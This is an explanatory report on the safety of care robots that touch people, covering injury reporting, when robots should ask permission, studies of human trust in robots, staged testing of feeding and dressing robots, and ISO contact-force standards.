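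Reports of injuries from medical devices in the United States go into a public FDA database called MAUDE. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that manufacturers, distributors and facilities such as hospitals must report suspected problems, while doctors and patients can do so voluntarily. The reports can reveal new kinds of failure, but they can't be used to calculate an injury rate. *Aesthetic Medical Device Adverse Events and Recalls* (Chen, 2026) notes that the database doesn't record how many procedures went well, and that a report doesn't prove the device caused the harm. Chen analyzed 432,301 reports on aesthetic devices, about 80% of them on breast implants, and gave no separate figure for hair-transplant robots.

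FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Computer assisted hair harvesting system accessory* (2013) covers the worldwide recall of 830 units of an ARTAS part that stretches the scalp while the robot works. Customers had found residue on the part's pins, a compound of iron and chlorine left by poor cleaning at the factory. The pins are used near broken skin, but the notice doesn't mention an injury.

Lash robots may fall outside this reporting system. The FDA treats eyelash extensions and their glue as cosmetics, and beauty studios, unlike hospitals, have no duty to report device injuries. If a search of MAUDE found nothing about LUUM, that could mean either that nobody had been hurt or that nobody had to report an injury. Public records therefore don't establish how often cosmetic robots injure people.

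### When the robot should ask

A robot can prevent some lasting errors by asking first, but it can't ask about everything. A simple rule is to ask when:

chance of error × harm > cost of asking

The harm of a mistake and the burden of answering a question have to be on the same scale. Suppose a missed bite counts as 1, a wrong cut as 100, and answering a question as 0.5.

| Action | Chance of error | Harm | Chance × harm | Ask? |
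|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to pick up a piece of food | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | No |
| Cut the fringe to its final length | 1% | 100 | 1 | Yes |
| Cut the fringe, leaving it 2 cm too long | 1% | 5 | 0.05 | No |

The robot is 25 times as likely to miss the food as to spoil the fringe, but only the final cut justifies asking the person first. The last row shows an equally useful result, which is that leaving the hair too long at first makes most errors correctable and lets the robot do much of the work without interrupting anyone.

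The rule assumes that asking prevents the error, but often it doesn't. A client can say whether she wants a shorter fringe, but she can't tell that the camera has misjudged the position of her forehead by 2 cm. A better version multiplies the left side by the share of errors that asking would prevent. If asking would prevent only 40% of wrong cuts, the left side for the final cut falls from 1 to 0.4, which is too low to justify asking. The danger remains, so the robot needs a different safeguard, such as a guard on the blades.

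One question before a haircut is welcome, but by the fiftieth the client may be saying yes without listening. A robot that makes 200 cuts with a 1% chance of error each time has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong, so under the rule it would ask 200 times. In that case, the designer should improve the robot or change how it cuts before adding any questions.

For the worst injuries, nobody knows the probability well enough to use the rule. To show that a feeding robot injures an eye less than once in 100,000 approaches, its developers would need about 300,000 approaches without an injury. One person eating three meals a day, with 30 bites per meal, would take about nine years to reach that number.

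### Whose estimate of harm counts

The figure of 100 for a wrong cut is invented, and only the client can supply a real one. One client may not care how his hair looks as long as it is out of his eyes. Another may have grown hers for religious reasons and regard any cut as a serious wrong. An engineer who averaged their answers would make the robot ask the first client too often and would badly underestimate the harm to the second.

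Even a perfect estimate of harm wouldn't settle whether the robot needs permission. Suppose a robot could trim a sleeping woman's hair exactly as she likes it, with no chance of error. Under the rule, it wouldn't ask her first, but it should, because the hair is hers. The rule is suitable for deciding whether to interrupt a task she has already agreed to, but not for deciding whether the robot may start one.

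There is almost no evidence on how much risk of an irreversible mistake people would accept from a robot. The tolerance figures from feeding research concern errors the robot corrected within moments. Researchers don't appear to have asked care recipients what chance of a ruined haircut, lost lashes or an injured eye they would accept in return for more independence. LUUM's clients accept some risk, but they are mostly able-bodied people buying a luxury, and they can go to a human lash artist instead.

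Surveys would work for learning which risks care recipients would accept, since injuring people to find out would be unethical. Medical researchers already ask patients to choose between imaginary treatments with different benefits and risks. A care recipient could similarly choose between a weekly haircut by a robot that spoils one cut in 50 and a monthly visit from a hairdresser. Her answer might depend heavily on whether the hairdresser really comes every month.

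### Choosing a safeguard

| Safeguard | Works best against | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | A result the client doesn't want | The picture is wrong, or the danger is force, which it doesn't show |
| Small reversible steps | Wrong length, pressure or position | The first step can already do lasting harm |
| Physical barrier | Cuts, jabs and hard pushes | It gets in the way of the task, or the harm comes from something else, such as glue |
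| Human confirmation | Unusual situations and misunderstandings | The person is tired, distracted or too slow |

For a haircut, previews and small steps provide most of the protection against lasting mistakes. The client should see the planned style on a picture of her own head, from the front and back. The robot should then cut one small section and stop so she can look at it. Even a short test section takes weeks to grow back, so it should be somewhere inconspicuous, such as underneath at the back. A comb-shaped guard can keep the blades from cutting closer than the agreed length.

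Working in small steps doesn't prevent eye injuries, because the first contact may do the damage. A physical barrier has to come first. Glasses could protect people's eyes while a robot cuts their hair or feeds them with a fork, if they don't interfere with the camera that locates the face. Glasses can't be worn during lash extensions, so LUUM's light, detachable wands matter more than any warning its robot could give.

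Human confirmation is the most flexible safeguard, but also the easiest to overrate. A lash artist who has watched a robot work perfectly for months will probably start looking at her phone. She is more likely to catch an error if she has a specific check to do at a set moment, such as inspecting the first five lashes, than if she has to watch the machine for half an hour.

Someone also needs to be nearby because a diner can choke even when the robot makes no mistake. She may choke on a suitable piece of chicken, delivered gently when she asked for it. A speech and language therapist can advise beforehand which foods she can swallow safely and how small the pieces should be, and the robot can hold back the next bite while she chews. If she still chokes, the arm has to move clear, and somebody who knows how to clear an airway has to reach her within a minute or two.

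## Measuring trust and judging whether it is deserved

People can say they trust a robot without relying on it. They can also rely on it without trusting it, as when a man with nobody else to feed him lets a robot bring a fork to his face every day but dreads it each time. Whether the robot deserves trust depends on how well it does the task and what happens when it fails, so it can't be judged from his words or behaviour. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) distinguishes over-trust, where people's trust exceeds what the robot can do, from under-trust, where it falls short. Over-trust might lead a caregiver to go out while the robot feeds someone, and under-trust might leave a feeding arm that works well unused.

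### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it, which is cheap and easy to repeat, but they often don't define it. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 articles and found that ten did not define trust. Nine relied on questions the researchers had written themselves, seven used validated scales, and eight combined several measures.

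Even validated trust scales measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) compares two common ones. On the first, people rate the robot's performance, such as the percentage of the time it was reliable. On the second, they report how they felt during the interaction, such as whether the robot's movements made them uneasy. A feeding arm that never misses but swings past the diner's eyes could score well on the first and badly on the second. A third questionnaire has separate ratings for competence, reliability and benevolence, meaning the robot's apparent intent to act in the user's interest. *Intent-Handover* (2025) used it to study a robot that hands people objects, and separately measured how safe participants felt about the gripper touching their hand. Studies of personal care should also measure felt safety separately, because a person may think a robot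 is competent and still not feel safe when it touches them.

Behavioural measures record what people do, such as whether they follow a robot's advice or bet money on it, and are much rarer than self-reports. In a review of how eerie-looking robots and virtual characters affect trust, *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) counted 46 studies that used only self-reports and seven that also observed decisions or actions. Some researchers also record bodily signals, but *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) warns that these are hard to interpret. When a robot feeds someone, for example, the person's heart might race from fear of the fork or from the effort of holding her head up.

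People's behaviour can contradict what they say about a robot. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) describes an experiment at the University of Hertfordshire in which people rated a faulty robot as less trustworthy than a working one. More than half the participants nevertheless followed odd requests from the robot, such as pouring orange juice over a plant. They may have been humouring the experimenters, so obedience isn't a reliable measure of trust either. In the robot-nurse experiment, people who would have preferred no touch still let the robot wipe their arm again.

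Trusting a home robot too much could endanger someone's health. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined what people do when a family's healthcare robot contradicts somebody's memory. Many participants were likely to follow the robot even when they suspected that it had malfunctioned or that someone had tampered with it. If the disagreement is about whether a woman has already taken her tablets, following a faulty robot could lead her to take a double dose.

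### How serious an error is, and when it happens

In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues tested how errors of different severity affect trust. They analysed answers from 154 people who followed an online storyboard about living with a robot called Jace. In one version, Jace did ten household tasks perfectly. In the other four versions, it made three mistakes, did four tasks well and then made three more mistakes. Some mistakes were trivial, such as picking up the wrong puzzle piece, and others were severe, such as bringing a dishwasher tablet instead of paracetamol.

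The story ended with a fire in the kitchen. Participants could leave it to Jace, fight it themselves, fight it together, or get out with the robot and call the fire brigade. Those who had seen no mistakes were more likely to leave the fire to Jace, while those who had seen severe mistakes at both the start and the end were more likely to fight it themselves.

This is reasonable evidence that severity matters. Rossi and colleagues also conclude that severe errors do more damage early on, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Results for the versions that mixed severe and trivial mistakes in different orders didn't differ significantly from chance, so this conclusion depends heavily on a second study with six participants.

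In one study, six people each visited a real house twice a week for three weeks to spend time with a robot. The robot made its serious mistakes on the first day for three of them and on the last day for the other three. It passed on their personal information to a visitor, and an experimenter rushed into the kitchen pretending that the robot had left the gas on. At the end, a fire alarm sounded. None of the three who saw the mistakes on the first day wanted the robot's help with the fire. Of the three who saw them on the last day, two left the fire to the robot and one chose to tackle it with the robot.

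Groups of three are too small to establish a pattern, but if this one is real, it is worrying. Two people trusted a robot with a fire even though, as far as they knew, it had left the gas on that day. Five uneventful visits may have outweighed what they had just seen. Similarly, after a month of meals without incident, someone fed by a robot might dismiss the first jab from its fork as a fluke when it is a sign that a part is wearing out.

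The fire is also an odd test of trust, because calling the fire brigade is sensible whatever a person thinks of the robot. A person might also be willing to let a robot fight a fire but not wash her back.

### Clumsy failures and smooth mistakes

A robot can fail by fumbling the right task or by doing the wrong task well. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of failure in an online experiment with 326 people. Participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before and after each video, they bet $2 on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

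| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it (a slip) | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle, then froze (a lapse) | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

The last three failures are mistakes in the plan, which the robot carried out smoothly. They reduced trust in the robot less than the slip or the freeze did, and throwing away the thermos did not reduce it at all. Of the people who saw the thermos video, 42% thought the robot had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table. The evidence for an overall difference between the five failures is weak, because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

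This pattern would be dangerous in personal care. A robot that drops a strawberry looks incompetent but does no harm, while one that smoothly feeds thin soup to a woman who can safely swallow only thickened liquids looks competent even though she could choke. If she reacts as the viewers did, she will lose trust in the robot when it drops the strawberry but keep trusting it when it feeds her the soup.

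There are reasons to doubt that she would. She has far more at stake than $2, and she would notice if a robot gently washed her chest when she had agreed only to have her arms washed. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a real robot that sometimes froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. Participants trusted the robot less when it ignored a wrong placement than when it admitted one, which suggests that people can mind a wrong plan. Perhaps they care more about a wrong plan when it spoils something they are working on.

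Trusting a robot because it moves smoothly is most dangerous when the person can't see or feel that its plan is wrong. The robot might rub the wrong cream into her back or cut the hair at the back of her head too short, with a light, steady touch in either case. It should say what it is about to use and where, so she can catch the mistake before the smooth movement reassures her. A caregiver should also check choices she can't judge herself, such as how thick the soup is.

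### Harm from a mistake and harm from a choice

Trust can also depend on why the robot caused harm. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), had 44 students carry out two missions each in a military computer game. A virtual partner, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way and was supposed to detect explosives. During each mission, a bomb went off a few metres ahead. In one mission, the partner later explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the bomb. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

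The students rated their partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence and integrity, which here means sticking to acceptable principles.

| Explanation | When the students gave ratings | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Before the explosion | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| | After the explosion | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| | After the explanation | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Quickest route | Before the explosion | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
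| | After the explosion | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| | After the explanation | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The partner's perceived benevolence recovered almost completely after it blamed its sensor, but fell further after it admitted putting the students at risk on purpose. This was true of both the human and the robot. Every mission included an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one. The students weren't significantly less willing to take the partner on another mission after it admitted the risk was deliberate.

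Kox and colleagues point out that a robot's choices reflect its developers' preferences. A feeding arm might press too hard because its sensor failed, or because a care agency set it to finish meals quickly. The diner would be right to judge these differently, since the agency's priorities will remain. But this also gives the agency a reason to blame the sensor. Someone independent should be able to check the robot's settings and records before the diner accepts that explanation.

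### Trust after a wash or a drink

Few studies have measured trust before and after a robot touches people. *A Study of Perceived Safety for Soft Robotics in Caregiving Tasks* (du Pasquier, Grannen and colleagues, 2025) did so with 106 people aged 18 to 89 at the opening of a robotics centre at Stanford University. Each person sat with an arm on a table while a robot with a soft gripper swept a towel along it three times. The share who rated their trust in robots 7 out of 7 rose from 21.3% to 39.6%, and the share who rated it 1 to 3 fell from 14.8% to 2.8%.

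The increase is large, but the study doesn't show that the soft gripper caused it. No comparison group tried a rigid gripper, and the researchers compared the two grippers only on a mannequin's arm. People who volunteer for a demonstration at a robotics centre may also be more inclined than most to enjoy it. The question was about trust in robots, so the answers don't show whether anyone would let this one wash them at home.

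Three good strokes are very little evidence that a robot is reliable. A robot that got half its strokes wrong would still get three in a row right one time in eight. The demonstration took less than five minutes, with the arm on marked positions, and du Pasquier and colleagues were still improving the robot's ability to detect contact. Participants had good reason to conclude that a robot can wipe an arm gently, but much less reason to increase their trust in robots in general.

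A hidden operator makes it even harder to judge whether trust is warranted. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* (2025), Sørensen reports on nine wheelchair users aged 27 to 78 who met a humanoid called EVE in a Norwegian hospital room fitted out as a flat. EVE tidied up, opened a bag of crisps and brought each person a drink in the way they preferred. It held a bottle for one woman while she drank through a straw. A person in the next room was controlling EVE through a virtual-reality headset, though it appeared to work by itself. In a final task, participants knowingly called on a remote operator, who scratched one man's head with a stick. The researchers revealed the hidden operator at the end of the study.

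All nine participants said they would trust the robot, although one wanted a log of remote connections. They accepted mistakes such as a dropped object, and three said this was fine "as long as it correct its mistakes". But they didn't want the robot for personal care, and one ruled out help in the bathroom. A single question about trust would not have revealed this distinction. Their caution seems well judged, because they had seen the robot at work and concluded that it couldn't manage tasks such as fitting a breathing mask.

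Participants had mostly seen a skilled person working through a machine. This was fair evidence that EVE's body could hold a bottle steady, but not that its software could decide when to tilt the bottle or let go. If the manufacturer later replaced the operator with software, users would have to judge the robot again. Some of the participants' trust didn't come from watching EVE. Those with children at home expected that any robot would be safe before it went into use, and one compared it to an alarm company that the law could punish for spying on him.

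### Winning trust back

Trust repair is the attempt to restore trust after a failure. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) lists apologies, explanations, promises and compensation among the methods. Researchers borrowed most of these from studies of how people reconcile.

In Tabatabaei and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the robot responded to its failures in one of three ways. It ignored the failure, apologised vaguely and asked the participant to fix anything that needed fixing, or named the fault, apologised and corrected any misplaced or dropped piece itself. Both kinds of apology raised trust after a failed grip or a wrong placement, but neither made a significant difference after a freeze. The vague apology did about as well as the specific one with a repair, which is a little alarming because a robot that can detect only that "something might have gone wrong" deserves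 less trust than one that can find and fix the fault.

Promising to do better after a mistake is a risky way for a robot to regain trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which such a promise raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that promised and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three failures, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored people's belief in a robot's ability or integrity. *When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests that in such experiments the next failure may come before trust has had time to recover.

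Doing the job well also helps a robot regain trust. After two successful videos, 95% of Violette and colleagues' participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. Those whose first video had ended in failure still scored it lower than the others did (3.88 against 4.58). None of these experiments tested compensation. After an injury, any money would have to come from the manufacturer, the care provider or an insurer, and the injured person might value an extra caregiver visit more.

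Researchers also do not appear to have tested any of these methods after a robot physically hurt someone. The failures in the puzzle experiment were designed to be harmless, and the bomb in the game was virtual. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, plan to test whether jokes work less well after severe errors, but they will use an online simulation of a warehouse. Researchers could interview people after a robot accidentally knocks them in a home trial, and again a week later.

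Trying to restore trust straight after an injury is also questionable. If a robot's fork has cut a woman's gum, her distrust is reasonable, and an apology that removed it would leave her less careful around the same faulty machine. Engineers should first find and fix the cause. Then a person should explain what went wrong, show her the repaired robot working at a distance, and accept her decision if she never wants it near her again.

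### What storyboards and videos leave out

Some of these studies varied a robot's errors and others had robots touch people, but none varied the errors of a robot that was washing, feeding, grooming or otherwise touching someone.

| Study | Participants | What they experienced | Errors the researchers planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues, storyboard | 154 | Pictures online | Trivial and severe |
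| Rossi and colleagues, house | 6 | Real robot, household tasks | Severe, early or late |
| Kox and colleagues | 44 | Computer game in a laboratory | Explosion, by mistake or choice |
| Violette and colleagues | 326 | Videos online | Slips, freezes and wrong plans |
| Tabatabaei and colleagues | 54 | Real robot, puzzles | Failed grips, freezes and wrong placements |
| du Pasquier and colleagues | 106 | Real robot wiping an arm | None |
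| Sørensen | 9 | Real robot fetching and serving | None |

Studies that use pictures and videos can show how people judge a robot's competence from its actions, but they can't reproduce pain, a cold sponge or the inability to turn away. Violette and colleagues note that some online results have held up in person, with only the size of the effect changing, while others have changed in kind. A slip that lowers trust by 3.4 points when a robot misses a bottle might eliminate trust entirely when it misses a person's mouth.

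Video studies may be a better guide to how caregivers and relatives judge a robot, since they also watch from outside and have to decide whether to leave the room. If smooth movement keeps online viewers from noticing that a robot's plan is wrong, it could do the same to a tired son watching a robot feed his mother lunch.

Studying people in person doesn't guarantee useful results either. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) had people rate how safe they felt with a caregiving robot, but each scenario had five participants, aged 20 to 26. Their ratings are weak evidence of how safe an 80-year-old with stiff shoulders would feel.

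### Checking trust against performance

To find out whether trust is warranted, researchers should compare what the user expects with what the robot does:

trust gap = expected success rate − actual success rate

A positive gap between expected and actual success rates means over-trust, and a negative gap means under-trust. In FEAST's home trial, 87% of pickups and 92% of transfers were successful. A user who had expected 70% and 99% would have under-trusted the robot by 17 percentage points on pickups and over-trusted it by 7 on transfers, when it was near her face. A questionnaire that averaged her answers would have hidden both errors, including the over-trust that could hurt her.

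Judging whether trust is deserved requires looking at the conditions as well as the task. The man who tested the Washington feeding arm at home trusted it in good light but steered it himself when reflections interfered with the face detection. His overall trust rating might have looked mediocre even though he was using the robot very sensibly.

This method works for errors that happen often enough to count. It fails for rare injuries, because people learn almost nothing about them from ordinary use. In 100 meals of 30 bites, a robot approaches the diner's face about 3,000 times. Even at an appalling rate of one eye injury per 10,000 approaches, there would be a 74% chance of no injury in all 100 meals. The diner would probably trust the robot completely by then. She can't discover this kind of danger from her own meals, so she has to depend on the people who tested the robot, and they should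 show her what they found.

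## Testing a close-contact robot before home use

A sensible test programme for a feeding or dressing robot starts where nobody can get hurt. Developers list what could go wrong, run the robot in simulation and try it on a mannequin. They then test it with volunteers without impairments, next with the people it is meant for, and finally in a supervised trial in somebody's home. Each stage is closer to ordinary use than the last and can reveal faults that did not appear earlier.

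### Listing what could go wrong

Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, tried two standard methods of hazard analysis on Baxter, a two-armed robot that helps people put on jackets and shoes. They used SHARD, a method from software engineering, to look for the robot's errors. The analyst draws a flowchart of the task and applies five guide words to every step. Applied to pulling up a sleeve, they might produce these hazards:

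| Guide word | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Omission | The robot never pulls, and the wearer waits with her arm in the air |
| Commission | It pulls after she has told it to stop |
| Early | It pulls before her hand is in the sleeve |
| Late | It pulls after she has lowered her arm |
| Value | It pulls too hard or in the wrong direction |

The team analyzed the user's errors with STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. For example, the wearer might lose her balance or turn to answer someone while the robot moves as planned. The team identified 105 hazards with SHARD and 41 with STPA.

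A second researcher then looked for gaps in the analysis. The analysis covered the timing of joint movements poorly, although dressing depends on it. It included ways another person might distract or injure the user, but not ways the robot might injure a relative or pet within reach. It also barely covered the user's health or effects that build up over months. A robot that keeps mistiming its movements may only annoy the user at first, but after a few months she may have stopped trusting it. Help that comes too often could also make her more dependent. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues suggest adding the guide word "periodically" and having clinicians judge the answers.

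A list of what could go wrong would help, but it will never be complete, because the possibilities multiply. A flowchart of 20 steps with five guide words gives 100 entries to consider. If the user may be calm, distracted or in pain, and may be alone, with a relative or with a dog, the total rises to 900. The model checkers that verify SLEEC rules also find only the faults that somebody thought to specify. A care recipient and a nurse should therefore help to write the list, because they know which of the 900 situations come up every week.

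The team's severity scale also ends at strains, sprains and incapacity. This may be enough for a robot that helps someone put on a jacket, but a feeding robot's scale needs further levels for choking and the loss of an eye. The emergency stop should also be listed as a hazard. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues point out that safety standards often recommend stopping, although a sudden stop could hurt someone whom the robot is dressing or helping to balance.

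### Washing a simulated person

Simulation lets developers repeat a dangerous movement thousands of times and discard the worst software before it reaches anyone. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated person with soft flesh and joints that move when pushed. A robot had to touch, push or scrub the person's forearm, upper arm or abdomen. The researchers ran each of three control programs 140 times and counted how many tasks it finished, and how many of those it finished on the correct body part without pressing too hard.

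| Control program | Finished the task | Finished it safely, in the right place | Median peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted movements, chosen by a language model | 72.9% | 56.4% | 19.5 N |
| VoxPoser, which plans a path from a map of the space | 27.9% | 27.9% | 1.5 N |
| π0.5, a general-purpose model with no training for this task | 0.7% | 0% | 15.4 N |

The scripted program finished 102 tasks but pressed too hard in 23 of them. A developer who reported only the 72.9% completion rate would have left out this excessive force. VoxPoser was gentle mainly because it did so little. It often reached the right part of the body but then failed to scrub or push it. Every contact recorded for π0.5 was on the wrong part of the body.

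The share of washes counted as "safe" depends heavily on the force limit, so readers need to know the limit to interpret the score. The study by He and colleagues used 35% of published pain thresholds, or 35 newtons for the arm and 21 for the abdomen. With a limit of 20% of those thresholds, the scripted program's score falls to 35.0%, and with the full thresholds it rises to 72.1%.

The simulated person also never flinches, shivers or pulls away. The researchers matched its softness to a care mannequin's by pushing a real robot against the mannequin's forearm and abdomen, and they reused the forearm values for the upper arm. The simulated flesh is therefore closer to a mannequin's than to an 80-year-old's. A program that fails in the simulator isn't ready to be used on a person, and one that passes is ready only for testing on a physical stand-in.

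### From a mannequin to a person

Testing on a mannequin adds real cloth, friction and motors. The mannequin can hold a posture all day, and testers can snag its sleeve on purpose without hurting anyone. In *A quantitative analysis of dressing dynamics for robotic dressing assistance*, Chance, Jevtić and colleagues (2017) had a Baxter robot put a jacket on both a mannequin and people, in several postures and with different clothes underneath, to find out which sensors could recognise the clothing and detect errors such as a snag.

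A force sensor (load cell) identified the clothing with 72% to 97% accuracy. A cheaper motion sensor was 40% to 72% accurate by itself, but about 98% accurate in combination with the robot's built-in sensors. Snags were hard to detect from the cheap sensors' raw readings, but software that applied machine learning to those readings missed no more than 5% of snags.

Missing one snag in 20 is a good result for research equipment, but a robot used at home with that miss rate would still need a force limit as another safeguard. If a sleeve snagged once a day, the robot could miss about 18 snags a year.

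When a robot dresses a mannequin, the forces come from the robot and the cloth. A person adds her own by pushing her hand down the sleeve, leaning towards the robot or shrugging the jacket into place. Software trained only on a mannequin could easily misclassify this help as a snag, or the reverse. Developers should expect to reset their force thresholds when they move to people. They should also keep some people's data out of the training and test the software on those people, because it will be used by new owners whose data it was not trained on.

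### Volunteers with something else on their minds

Volunteers without impairments can describe discomfort, and most can move away if something goes wrong. They also tend to give the robot their full attention, which few people do when dressing at home. In *A Study on the Effects of Cognitive Overloading and Distractions*, Camilleri, Dogramadzi and Caleb-Solly (2022) measured how much this attention matters. A Baxter robot helped 18 people aged 18 to 34 into a jacket 30 times each, replaying the same recorded movements every time.

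For the first ten dressings, participants had nothing else to do. During the next ten, they memorised letters shown on a screen. During the last ten, the researchers set off a fire alarm and asked unexpected questions. A dressing failed if the person didn't move in time with the robot and an arm missed its sleeve.

| Condition | Failed dressings | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No other task | 2 of 180 | 1% |
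| Memorising letters | 41 of 180 | 23% |
| Fire alarm and questions | 9 of 180 | 5% |

Because the robot moved the same way each time, the extra failures came from changes in how people moved. A motion-capture suit tracked their joints, and the researchers give the example of one participant whose movements looked clearly different during the memory task. Only two people had no failed dressings during that task, and they made the most mistakes with the letters, apparently because they focused on the dressing instead.

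The 5% failure rate for distractions probably understates the problem, because each person was distracted only twice in ten dressings. The nine failures work out to one for every four distractions. Everyone also did the three parts in the same order, so they had practised at least 20 times by the last one.

Participants rated the robot as predictable and the collaboration as secure despite the failures, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the problem. A developer who tested only in a quiet room could truthfully report 99% success for a robot that fails almost a quarter of the time when the wearer is distracted. Tests should include distractions such as a television, a phone call and a conversation.

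Tests on healthy young adults can't show how pain, fatigue or dementia would change these figures. Even if volunteers imitate a tremor, they don't have fragile skin or feel the fear of someone who knows she can't move away.

### Choosing the intended users

Testing with care recipients shows whether the robot suits the bodies it was built for. Half of the 87 papers that Nanavati and colleagues surveyed included no such testing. The choice of participants can matter as much as their number.

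Suppose one intended user in ten has a strong bite reflex. A random group of 12 has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of including nobody with one, and a group of 29 is needed for a 95% chance of including at least one such person. Developers do better if they use the hazard list to recruit the people most likely to make the robot fail. For a dressing robot, this means people with stiff shoulders, spasms, poor sight or unclear speech, as well as people who have no feeling in an arm and so can't report that the sleeve is hurting it. Each report should also give the number of people who declined or dropped out, because those who found the robot frightening may be missing from the averages.

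Recruiting the hardest cases gives a poor estimate of the average success rate, but it quickly shows whom the robot can't yet serve. The supplier can then exclude those people or change the robot.

A laboratory session is also short. An hour of gentle washing won't reveal a rash that develops after three weeks, so longer trials have to follow.

### Supervised use at home

Homes have conditions that engineers remove from the laboratory. The Washington feeding arm had transferred almost every bite on campus, but at home, reflections confused its face detection. A supervised home trial can reveal such problems, as well as how long set-up takes and what happens if a cat jumps on the table.

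The supervisor can also hide faults by fixing them. If she straightens a fork or restarts the software, she should record that the user couldn't have finished the meal alone. A robot that has only worked with an engineer watching hasn't been tested for unsupervised use, so she should then withdraw in stages, first to the next room and later to somewhere a few minutes away, while the user practises calling for help.

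### Which safety standard applies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main robot safety standards, but a feeding arm can fall outside all of them. *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482, 2014) covers servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It allows for intended contact but excludes medical devices. When ISO published it, there was no complete, internationally recognised set of pain or injury limits.

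The second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached its final draft by mid-2026. It covers personal and commercial robots and again excludes medical uses. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, from the testing company Intertek, already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026", so a buyer should ask which edition a robot was tested against.

The best-known contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for factory robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2016) states that it doesn't apply to non-industrial robots, though its principles may be useful for them. ISO has since included the same limits in ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which excludes healthcare, aids for physically impaired people and consumer products.

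| Standard | Covers | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Medical devices, industrial robots |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Personal and commercial service robots | Medical and industrial uses |
| ISO/TS 15066:2016 | Industrial robots working near people | Non-industrial robots |
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Industrial robot installations | Healthcare, disability aids, consumer products |

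A feeding arm sold as a medical device is therefore outside all four. Medical electrical standards still apply, and Delgado Bellamy and colleagues mention one for robots that compensate for or alleviate an impairment. They found no standard with guidance on tasks in which contact is central, and they want one integrated standard that treats safe, continuous contact as a goal.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards for these robots also lagged behind the technology. Two projects may narrow the gap. *Collaborative Safety*, from the German standards body DIN, describes work on new contact thresholds that began in June 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft in April 2026, is meant to set common rules for industrial and service robots.

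### Contact limits made for workers

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 come largely from tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how engineers turn such a limit into a maximum speed. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the soft tissue. The robot has to arrive slowly enough that the spring never pushes back harder than the limit:

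maximum speed = (force limit ÷ √stiffness) × √(1 ÷ robot mass + 1 ÷ body mass)

For the face, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives a force limit of 65 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 4.4 kg. Under ISO/TS 15066, the robot's effective mass is half the arm's moving mass plus its load, so an arm with 7 kg of moving parts and a half-kilogram tool has an effective mass of 4 kg. The formula then gives a maximum speed of 16 cm per second.

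However, the formula assumes that the head can recoil. If the diner's head is against a headrest, her face can't move away, so the last term disappears and the maximum speed falls to 12 cm per second. A fork moving at 14 cm per second would be too fast for her, even though it would be within the limit for a standing worker. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification has no separate calculation for a trapped body part, and they recommend using the stricter version. In personal care, the person has a mattress, headrest or chair behind them most of the time.

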